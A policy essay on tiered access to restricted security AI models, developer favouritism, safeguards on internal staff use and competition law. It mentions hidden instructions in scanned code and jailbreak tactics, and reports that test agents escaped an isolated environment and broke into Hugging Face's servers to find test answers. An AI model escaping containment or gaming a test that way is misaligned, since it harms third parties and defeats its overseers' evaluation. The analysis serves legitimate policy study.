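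A developer's clearest natural advantage is in monitoring, but outsiders can agree to closer observation. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists in Anthropic's verification programme as accepting more surveillance in return for fewer filters. Members don't have to meet every condition on the first day. Those with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the programme.

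A record of compliance takes time to build, which puts new firms at a disadvantage. Toh and Jain would consider a system's incident history and give the narrowest access to systems not yet shown to be safe. Applied evenly, this would hold back a developer's own new product as well as an outside customer's. Claude Security had a record by August. Hundreds of organisations had tested a preview, and the product had run on the generally available Opus 4.7 since the end of April, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026). But some outside firms have records too. Anthropic's *How our partners are putting Opus to work for cybersecurity* reports that the security company Wiz uses Opus to run continuous penetration tests on more than 150,000 live assets a week.

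### How output-only access lowers the risk

On 21 August 2026, Anthropic moved Claude Security's scans to Mythos 5. Anthropic argued that the greatest danger comes from users with direct access, who can try to steer the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model.

Claude Security uses Mythos 5, a restricted model, only for scanning. A company's administrator turns on the scanner, and a user selects a repository, or store of code, to scan. To apply a suggested fix, the user opens Claude Code, which runs on whatever models the company could already use. A person has to approve every patch.

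This is a good argument, because an attacker with direct access can ask for an exploit, rephrase the request after a refusal, split the job into harmless-looking steps, and get help when the exploit fails. A fixed tool doesn't allow that back-and-forth. It also needs less sophisticated safeguards. A tool that returns only patches, for example, can reject any output that isn't a patch, whereas a classifier on open prompts has to predict whether each request is defensive. In June Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to stop people misusing a model with these cyber capabilities.

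The findings can still help attackers. The April version of Claude Security explained how to reproduce each flaw, which is a large step toward exploiting it. Anthropic says the scanner is for code the customer owns, but an attacker could copy a popular open-source program into a private repository and scan that. An attacker might also hide instructions in the code to mislead the model.

Narrowing a tool's output can make it safer, but it also removes features that defenders need. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that an engineer at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, found that an AI-assisted scan took little work compared with telling real bugs from convincing false ones. The surest way to confirm a bug is to exploit it, but an output-only scanner is designed not to help with that.

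### Putting numbers on the risk

A simple formula helps to compare the two kinds of access:

expected successful misuses = number of users × share who are malicious × chance that each one succeeds

All the figures in this table are invented:

| Kind of access | Users | Malicious share | Chance of success | Expected successful misuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access for vetted accounts | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.5 |
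| Developer's output-only tool | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Outside firm's tool, same controls | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Outside firm's tool, looser limits on output | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| Outside firm's tool, better identity checks | 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.1 |

The developer's output-only tool has a hundred times as many users as direct access does, but less expected misuse, because each malicious user is so unlikely to succeed. Ownership is not part of the formula, though it can change the inputs, for example if the developer is better at spotting malicious users. In that case, the developer should be able to say which input differs and why. Under the same formula, an outside firm with better identity checks has less expected misuse than the developer.

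The result depends heavily on guesses. If malicious users succeeded with the output-only tool 0.5 percent of the time instead of 0.2 percent, the tool would be as risky as direct access. Vetting should also lower the malicious share among people with direct access. If that share were 0.01 percent, direct access would give 0.05 expected misuses, a quarter of the output-only figure. But the formula counts every misuse equally, and someone who can direct the model could probably do more damage than someone with a list of flaws. If each misuse through direct access did ten times as much harm, direct access would again be riskier, even with the lower malicious share.

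The formula also helps decide how many tools to allow. If a second tool brings in 100,000 new users on the same terms, expected misuse doubles to 0.4. If the two tools split the original 100,000 users, it stays at 0.2. But attackers look for the weakest tool. If one tool lets malicious users succeed 1 percent of the time and all 100 of them find it, expected misuse rises to 100 × 1 percent, or 1.0, five times what it was with a single well-designed tool. This is a strong reason to set a minimum standard for every tool, but not to allow only the developer's own.

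### How long partners waited

Claude Security and its competitors had the same model, Opus 4.7, when Anthropic opened Claude Security's public beta in April. Six security companies, including CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security and Wiz, were building the model into their own tools. It was generally available, so nobody needed special permission to use it.

By contrast, CrowdStrike could not use Mythos in May in QuiltWorks, a security initiative it runs with partner firms, even though it belonged to Project Glasswing, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Providing Massive ‘Benefit’ To Partners With Access To Frontier AI Models*. Tenable, which sells software for finding weaknesses in company networks, describes its Glasswing work as internal research and evaluation. EconoTimes' *Cisco and IBM Plan Distinct Cybersecurity Uses for Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that IBM had also used Mythos only for internal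 work.

In August Anthropic told customers that partner tools with Mythos 5 were coming soon. These are the ones that companies have since launched or announced:

| Tool | What the customer gets | When | Delay after Claude Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Security (Anthropic) | Flaws in source code, with suggested fixes | 21 August 2026 | None |
| Frontier AI Exposure Analysis (Palo Alto Networks) | Weaknesses tested by experts, in order of urgency | Announced 21 August 2026 | Apparently none |
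| Adversary View (Tenable) | Chains of weaknesses in a network, with fixes | 16 November 2026 | 87 days |
| AI Defense with Mythos (Cisco) | Simulated attacks on the customer's AI systems | Announced 9 November 2026 for selected firms "soon" | At least 80 days |
| Concert Protect (IBM) | Flaws in source code, with proposed edits | Planned for early 2027 | More than four months |

Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is evidence against the simplest charge of favouritism. The company announced its service on the same day as Claude Security's upgrade, and the service is riskier than Claude Security because it tests whether attackers could exploit the weaknesses it finds. Palo Alto's experts guide and review the work. Anthropic was evidently willing to trust an outsider with more than its own scanner offers, given close supervision. Customers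 may not have been able to use the service immediately, since TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported that only the Claude Security scanning was live that day.

For a company that wanted to scan its own code without hiring experts, Claude Security had much less competition. Tenable's tool, which looks for ways an attacker could move through a network, became generally available in November (Cerkovnik, 2026, *Break more attack paths with Tenable One Adversary View*). Cisco's dates and regions could still change (Narcisi, 2026, *Cisco Puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming*). Concert Protect is the closest match to Claude Security because it also scans repositories and lets developers accept or reject the proposed edits. It has the longest delay of the products with a planned date.

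These delays alone don't measure favouritism, because Tenable had to build a product after it got permission, and IBM may be slower or more cautious. It would be fairer to compare the dates when Anthropic's product team and each partner could start building with Mythos 5, but those dates do not seem to be public.

The terms are also hard to compare. Claude Security customers pay for Mythos scans as ordinary usage under their existing plan, with no extra fee. It is unclear what partners pay Anthropic for the same work, and Le Monde Informatique's *Cisco et IBM vont intégrer Mythos à leurs outils de cybersécurité* (2026) describes separate conditions and timetables for Cisco and IBM. Anthropic has also already moved Claude Security to Mythos 5.2, and a partner that had to reapply for each new version would keep falling behind.

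### Reasons to trust the developer's own product more

A developer has a full record of what happens in its own product, including who the user is, what they clicked and what the model returned. But it may not know who is behind a partner's requests, which makes it harder to notice, for example, that one person is scanning the code of 20 unrelated companies.

Partners can supply much of the missing information. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) describes a tool in which the model has a fixed job and a registered target, and every test has a named operator. Cisco also logs the sessions, and its customers can stop a test partway through. According to *How it works* (Agrawal, 2026), Tenable limits what its AI can see and do, requires human approval for changes and records every action. These are the companies' own descriptions,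 so a developer would still have to check them. But Anthropic plans to let some customers keep their own records while it runs its automated monitors on those records. If Anthropic can monitor Mythos safely that way, holding Claude Security's logs is a weak reason to give Claude Security better access.

A better reason for caution is that each new partner, however careful, adds staff accounts, software and stored results that someone could steal or misuse. A developer can't review 50 partners at once, so it is reasonable to admit them gradually. But each month that a good defensive tool goes without access, its customers leave some of their own flaws unfixed. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's earlier restricted programme found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight live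 systems in twelve days, work that the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

The developer may also fear that a competitor will copy the model by training on its answers. Output-only access only partly prevents this. It keeps raw answers from the tool's users, but the engineers who build the tool usually have to write prompts and read the answers. The developer therefore has to check separately that a partner's staff can safely have direct access and that its customers can't misuse the finished tool. Anthropic's product engineers need the same kind of access, but they have no reason to copy a model their employer already owns.

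The developer could reduce this risk by running a tool whose steps the partner designed and giving the partner only the finished findings. The partner would then have to show its methods to a competitor, and many would refuse unless the developer kept the staff hosting the tool separate from its product team. The developer also has much more reason to fear copying by a company that trains its own large models than by one that only sells network scanners, which would have little use for a copy it couldn't afford to run or improve.

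### Reasons to doubt the developer's judgement

A developer that decides who is trustworthy has a conflict of interest. It chooses which risks count, how much evidence is enough and when its own product is ready, and it earns more if competitors fail. Its decisions can be biased even when it acts in good faith. Product managers know their own safeguards in detail and will naturally find a stranger's less convincing. They may also forgive a weakness in their own tool because they know it is temporary, but reject an outside customer's application for the same weakness.

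Insiders also make mistakes. TNW notes that the tests in which Anthropic's own models reached real organisations were misconfigured. Although this was not a failure of Claude Security, it is a reason not to let ownership replace controls.

The favoured product can also gain a lead that outlasts the restriction. Claude Security can run scheduled scans and send results to Slack or Jira, a task-tracking program. A security team that sets this up in September and trains its staff will have less reason to try IBM's scanner next year, even if both then run on the same model. By August, Claude Security had received four months of public feedback on an earlier model, and it could then receive more on Mythos while most competitors were still building. EconoTimes points out that the Cisco and IBM announcements included no performance measurements, so customers can't yet tell whether the later tools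 are better.

These arguments support a temporary difference in treatment when the developer can identify a specific control that an outsider lacks, but not a permanent difference based on ownership. In the August case, Anthropic had a good reason not to let everyone prompt Mythos 5. It had a weaker reason for letting its own narrow scanner go first, because a partner could build an equally narrow tool, although checking that tool would have taken some time.

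### A customer with past breaches

A customer that has broken the rules before is a harder case. Suppose a company called Northgate sells a code scanner. Last year it broke its contract with a developer by training a small model on answers from the developer's model. It now wants to build an output-only scanner on the same developer's restricted model.

The developer has good reason to be careful. Northgate's conduct is the best available evidence of whether it will keep its promises, and the developer can't see what happens to an answer after Northgate receives it. Better logging would not solve this, because the logs would look normal while Northgate copied the answers elsewhere. But the developer also competes with Northgate, and it alone decided that the breach was serious. The breach is strong evidence about the risk of copying, but it provides very little evidence about whether Northgate's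 users could turn the scanner into an attack tool.

The developer's response should therefore address copying. It could run the scanner itself, so that Northgate never received raw answers. It could also require an outside audit, or make Northgate wait a year and show a clean record with a less capable model. If Northgate had instead let strangers share verified accounts, these measures would not address the problem. The developer should insist on better identity checks in that case, and could refuse direct access while still allowing a tightly limited scanner.

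A change of owner complicates the decision about whether to trust a customer, as in OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor. A new owner's past breaches matter if the owner can see the model's answers or direct the people who handle them. Separate systems and staff would reduce that risk, but an owner with enough control could later end the separation, so the developer could reasonably ask for the right to suspend access immediately if that happened.

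If the developer would retrain its own product team after a similar breach and carry on, permanent exclusion is too harsh for Northgate. The developer does have more control over its own team, which it can inspect and reorganise. That difference might justify a longer suspension or more audits for Northgate, but not a lifetime ban.

### The same criteria for everyone

A workable rule would have four parts:

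1. Before its own product uses a restricted model, the developer publishes the criteria that the product has to meet, and outside customers can qualify under the same criteria.
2. It gives written reasons whenever it refuses a customer, and also when it admits its own product.
3. Any difference in treatment ends on a fixed date unless the developer renews it with new evidence.
4. A refused customer can appeal to someone with no stake in the developer's product sales.

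The rule allows unequal results. A developer could admit its own scanner and refuse ten others if the ten failed conditions that its own scanner met. It could also refuse direct access to everyone outside a small vetted group, because an output-only scanner and an open prompt are different uses with different risks.

Anthropic's verification programme already has published criteria for people who want direct access. The August announcement also comes close to meeting the first part of the rule for products, because it describes the same output-only design for Claude Security and partner tools. But it doesn't give a standard a company could test its tool against, and companies outside the existing partnerships could only register their interest.

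Under the rule, Anthropic would have had to publish such a standard before 21 August, which might have delayed Claude Security and left some customers' security flaws unfixed for longer. A limited head start would avoid this by letting the developer launch its own product first, as long as any outside tool that met the criteria got the same model within 60 days. The deadline would then have been 20 October. Two weeks before that, Anthropic was still only taking expressions of interest in outside products, so it would have had to move faster or explain in writing why it needed more time.

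The 60 days should run from the day the developer's own product team first gets access to the model until the day the outside firm has permission to use it. If the period ended when the firm launched a product, the developer would be at fault whenever the firm's engineers were slow. The developer would also have to record when its product team first got access, so that it couldn't secretly start the team months earlier and count the head start from launch day.

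The criteria should describe the result, such as identifying any user within an hour of a warning, and let companies decide how to achieve it. This makes it harder for a developer to tailor them to its own product. If only the developer's own product has qualified after a year, the person hearing appeals should ask whether each condition is necessary.

A company could also apply every criterion fairly but keep competitors waiting with slow reviews. One remedy is to put the developer's own products in the same queue, so that it also loses sales when there are too few reviewers. This copies the best feature of the BT rules, which made BT depend on the systems it offered its competitors. A shared queue could delay safety improvements to the developer's products, so urgent security fixes would need to skip it, whoever made the product.

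In an emergency, the developer should be able to cut off a customer first and explain afterwards, perhaps within three working days. An appeal should not restore access automatically, because a real attacker could use the weeks before a decision. The same emergency power has to apply to the developer's own product. If attackers find a way to extract exploits through a result format that several scanners share, suspending only the competitors' scanners would leave the danger in place and drive their customers to the developer.

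The written reasons should include which condition the customer failed and what would fix the problem. Details that could help an attacker should go only to the person who hears the appeal.

Whoever decides an appeal should probably not work for the developer. Toh and Jain compare three ways of deciding who belongs in which tier. Developers can decide quickly but without independent verification. Regulators have more authority but are slower and tend to use crude thresholds. An independent evaluation body, which Toh and Jain recommend, could certify decisions against published tests. Such a body would suit appeals too, but it would need to work fast and have staff who understand the safeguards and whom developers can trust with sensitive evidence. Anthropic has released three versions of Mythos 5 since June, so a customer who won an appeal after six months could get access to a model that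 its competitor had already stopped using.

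## Should safety limits also bind the developer's own staff and research?

Published criteria for products would not cover the developer's own staff, who may use a new model for weeks or months before any customer can, sometimes with its safeguards turned off. Some safety research requires turning safeguards off, but a model can do the most damage without them, and outsiders see very little of this work.

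### Why staff use models with fewer safeguards

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the April announcement. These periods of internal use seem to have become shorter since GPT-4, though outsiders often can't tell when they begin.

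Developers turn safeguards off mainly for testing. Some tests use a "helpful-only" model, a version that tries to comply with any request. Anthropic used one in a trial that measured how much Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols, compared with an older model and with no AI. If the model had refused many questions, it would have looked less dangerous than it was.

Staff also use unreleased models to look for flaws in other people's software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and to defend their own systems. A classifier that blocked requests for exploits would hinder both.

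In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) add that a developer knows its employees and controls their working environment, so it can accept risks that it wouldn't accept from anonymous customers. This is a fair point, but employees may be able to do things that customers normally can't, such as change a model's instructions, connect it to other AI systems or let it start training runs.

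### What can go wrong inside a developer

An employee or contractor could use an unrestricted model for an attack, or copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone with the copy could remove the remaining safeguards and run it anywhere. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is no easier for outside hackers to steal than a released one, so the added danger comes mainly from insiders.

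Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own controls. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests by others. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about what happened, although it depends on one model's ability to spot harmful requests. But Anthropic also said that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, which raises more concern about the controls themselves.

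A model can also go beyond its task unprompted. Inside a developer, it may have access to training systems, safety tests and private code, so it could damage research needed to make later models safe. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting agents use Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. But the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Continued monitoring therefore matters more than the initial review, though monitoring sometimes lapses. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the problems that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

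### How internal use can widen a research lead

A better internal model can also help a developer build its next one. In June 2026 Anthropic attributed 80 percent of its code to Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that the share for September was above 90 percent. But according to Kwon and Casper, chief executive Dario Amodei had already given a figure of about 90 percent by January, so these figures probably measure different things.

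Research is harder to measure than code. In September, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites another Anthropic figure, a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview. Neither figure measures how much faster research goes, because experiments also need computing time.

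Suppose a private model makes a developer's research 20 percent faster. Six weeks of private use then gives the developer 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 extra weeks of progress, which a competitor could probably make up. If the developer keeps the model to itself for a year, the lead grows to more than ten weeks, not counting any further gains from the models it builds in that time.

Anthropic already has a model that it intends only for internal use. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August assessment describes the model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", though the improvement is smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. In the same assessment, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.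 Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since their competitors would benefit too.

Safety limits on staff would do little about this lead, since a developer can apply them and still keep its best model to itself.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said it was measuring its models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment, without its usual safety classifiers. The agents escaped that environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test answers. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from a more capable research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

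According to a later technical report from OpenAI, the agents began reaching the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to some internal datasets and credentials but no tampering with its public models. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the Hugging Face breach the next day and announced this on 21 July. It has since acknowledged that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

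Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Hugging Face's investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands, so they ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The incident is still a good example of how unequal limits can do harm, because safeguards delayed the people responding to an attack by agents that had run without safeguards. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme.

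The safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI found afterwards that its production systems would have flagged the activity as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and tools it uses in Codex cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1 percent of the original level. Both findings are OpenAI's own. Its production classifiers would have made the test useless by blocking the hacking tasks in it, but instructions to stay within bounds and monitoring of the agents' actions would have interfered with the test much less.

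OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning more in internal coding than in research. It is now extending this monitoring to training and tests of its frontier models, and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. The most serious warnings go to staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a warning is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

### When a government order applied to Anthropic's staff

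The US directive that cut off customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 also applied inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and required the company to suspend access by any foreign national, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

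Anthropic turned both models off for every customer to ensure it complied, but it is unclear whether its American staff kept using them. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed showed only a few minor flaws that were already known. The government's letter gave no details, so this is only Anthropic's side of the dispute.

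The Commerce Department first let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026), then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). It remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the government, particularly about access by foreign nationals (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

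The directive is evidence that a government can impose the same limit on staff and customers within hours. But it was poorly targeted as a safety measure. If Fable 5's safeguards had a weakness, an American customer could exploit it as easily as a foreign customer could, and an employee with an unrestricted version would not need to. The directive could also have locked out foreign staff who were working on the safeguards. It affected other companies as well. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality.

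### What current rules require

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, explicitly covers internal use. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains its main duties, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the developer:

- reviews risks and safeguards before releasing a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally"
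- protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

SB 53 does not require developers to apply any particular safeguard to staff, let alone the ones customers get. Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively", and that the state receives summaries without the underlying data and has no independent way to verify them. Customers learn even less because, according to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. They also removed contractors from its whistleblower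 protections, although contractors may be the first to notice a problem like the missing biology filters.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers must state in each report whether the incident involved internal use, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But most of the definition of a critical safety incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether they had. New York's RAISE Act has almost the same rules on internal use but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

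The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act, is more specific than SB 53 about security. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories agree to keep a register of everywhere they store an unreleased model's weights, check the backgrounds of people who could get access to the weights, review that access at least every six months, and isolate models to make it harder for them to copy themselves elsewhere.

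Signatories must also assess risks throughout a model's life. By the time they put the model on the market, they must give the EU's AI Office a full report that includes how they have used it to develop or test other models. If a model never leaves the company, the AI Office may receive only a general description of the developer's safety processes. Kwon and Casper think using a model in a working system inside the company could count as putting it on the market, but this reading is untested.

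Delaney and colleagues document that developers' own frameworks also mention internal use. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for models with opportunities for serious sabotage. Google DeepMind's framework describes safeguards for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control, and OpenAI's requires safeguards that can withstand malicious insiders. But according to rud.is, offensive hacking is not one of the four threats in Anthropic's policy, even though it shaped much of the August risk report. Anthropic restricts many customers because of hacking risks, though its framework sets no formal threshold for those risks.

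A framework can also be unclear about when a duty begins. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic's policy required a risk discussion before the April announcement, because partner companies had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. The dispute is over whether such limited access was a "public deployment".

### Same limits, equivalent limits or disclosure

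The simplest rule would be to apply the same safeguards to staff and customers. Engineers who kept running into a badly tuned classifier would want to fix it, so developers would have the same incentive BT had once it shared its ordering systems with competitors. The rule is reasonable for a lot of everyday work, since an engineer writing billing software has no more need for exploits than a customer doing the same job.

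Identical limits don't work for safety testing. The EU code requires signatories to give their evaluation teams the model versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer could exempt those teams, but the exemption would have to be narrow, because a rule that exempted all "research" would cover hardly anyone working on the next model.

A developer could instead give evaluators and researchers different limits that leave no more risk than the customers' limits do:

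| Limit on customers | Possible internal equivalent |
|---|---|
| Identity checks | Background checks, and a review of access every six months |
| Classifiers that block risky requests | Isolated test systems, and monitoring of what the model does |
| Retention of traffic | Complete logs that the people running the test can't change |
| Account suspension | Someone on call who can stop a test at any hour |

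The EU code already takes this approach to security, letting a signatory replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Delaney and colleagues propose a similar standard for internal use as a whole, under which a developer would have to argue that such use adds no meaningful risk beyond that from publicly available systems.

A promise that internal use will pose "no more risk" than customer use is hard to check. Suppose customers' safeguards let through 2 percent of staged attacks, and an unrestricted internal model could do five times as much damage. To keep the expected damage per attempt the same, internal controls could let through only 0.4 percent. If none of n staged attacks succeeds, an auditor can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 3/n, so the auditor would need 3 / 0.004 = 750 staged attacks without a success. A developer could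 argue for a looser standard because far fewer people have internal access, but one insider may have much more time and opportunity than a typical customer.

Outside testing is practical, at least on a smaller scale. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Equivalent limits are probably the best rule for evaluation and research, but only if outside testers like Rein test them regularly. Such testing was far from normal at the end of 2025. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes internal use before release as largely outside external checks.

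Requiring only disclosure would slow research the least. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report which tasks their internal models do, how long the models run without human direction, who has access and how the developer has tested the safeguards. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted auditors would see sensitive details. Delaney and colleagues would also give developers 14 days to make a new safety argument when internal risk rises.

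Disclosure has drawbacks too. If a developer reported that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects more broadly that transparency alone is insufficient. The Hugging Face case supports this objection, because OpenAI could have reported accurately in June that it ran hacking tests without its production safeguards, and the agents could still have broken out in July.

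But disclosure does help with the developer's research lead, which safeguards on staff don't affect. If developers had to publish the date their staff first used each model, customers could at least see how long they had waited for it. If a model never went on sale, customers would learn that the developer had something better than it was selling.

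## What do competition law and current proposals require?

No competition authority appears to have ordered an AI developer to sell rivals the model that its own products run on. Regulators imposed such duties on telephone companies because those companies controlled a bottleneck, an input that rivals needed and could not realistically build themselves. A rival to BT that wanted its own wires would have had to dig up most of Britain's streets. The case for similar duties on AI developers depends largely on whether their models are as hard to replace.

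### Are AI models bottlenecks?

Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, called telephony "a highly imperfect analogy" for AI. In both industries, a company spends heavily before it serves its first customer and can then serve each additional one cheaply. But AT&T had more than 85 percent of American local telephone service before its break-up, and it used that position to sell its own equipment. The local companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing arm in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986, after the break-up.

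No AI developer has a comparable share. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic received 40 percent of spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent, Google 21 percent and Meta 8 percent. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares. Here it is 40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 2,834, well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. But OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023, so a leader can lose its position within two years.

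Customers can also turn to open-weight models. The best of them was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Epoch AI also estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A firm that cannot buy the best model today may therefore be able to run a similarly capable one on its own machines next year, at a much lower cost.

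Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a market can have a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has real power for the few months after a major release. A startup can lose its customers in that time. They also point out that developers have reasons to favour companies they don't own. OpenAI's Startup Fund, for example, invested in Harvey, which competes with other legal startups that use OpenAI's models.

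A general model is not a bottleneck for most customers, although a firm with high switching costs may be stuck with one supplier for a while. Restricted security models are closer to a bottleneck. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers known to sell models like Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI has approved only a small number of customers, so a scanner company that Anthropic turns away can't count on getting access from OpenAI.

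American and European officials disagree about how much competition there is. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He pointed to almost weekly model releases and was more worried about chips, power and construction.

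Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, was more concerned about the AI companies themselves. On 14 September she warned of a high concentration of economic power and defended European regulation as a way to spot problems with AI quickly, according to laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026). Three days later, she said in a New York speech that traditional enforcement "could sometimes come late" in digital markets, so these markets also needed rules set in advance, according to an extract published by the European Commission. She wanted to stop big technology companies from "leveraging their dominance of the past into AI". She also argued that competition mitigates AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Her worry about past dominance fits Google much better than Anthropic or OpenAI, which have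 no older monopoly to extend.

### When US law requires a company to supply a rival

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers, even if it has a monopoly. The leading case, *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), began when Bell Atlantic, which later became Verizon, left competitors' orders unfilled in New York. In March 2000, regulators made it pay $10 million to competitors and $3 million to the US Treasury. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T then sued Bell Atlantic under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which bans monopolisation.

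The Supreme Court rejected the claim. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage investment, require judges to set prices and terms, and give competitors opportunities to collude. It also gave weight to telephone regulators' existing supervision of Verizon.

The Court left a narrow exception, based on *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains had ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that owner lift tickets even at full retail price. It had given up a profitable arrangement, which suggested that it wanted to harm its rival. Verizon, by contrast, offered the services in dispute only because a 1996 law required it to.

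An AI developer that cuts off a paying API customer looks a little like the ski company in Aspen Skiing, while one that has never sold its restricted model to outside scanner companies looks more like Verizon in Trinko. US law is therefore least likely to help outside customers in disputes over tiered access, because they usually want something the developer has not sold before.

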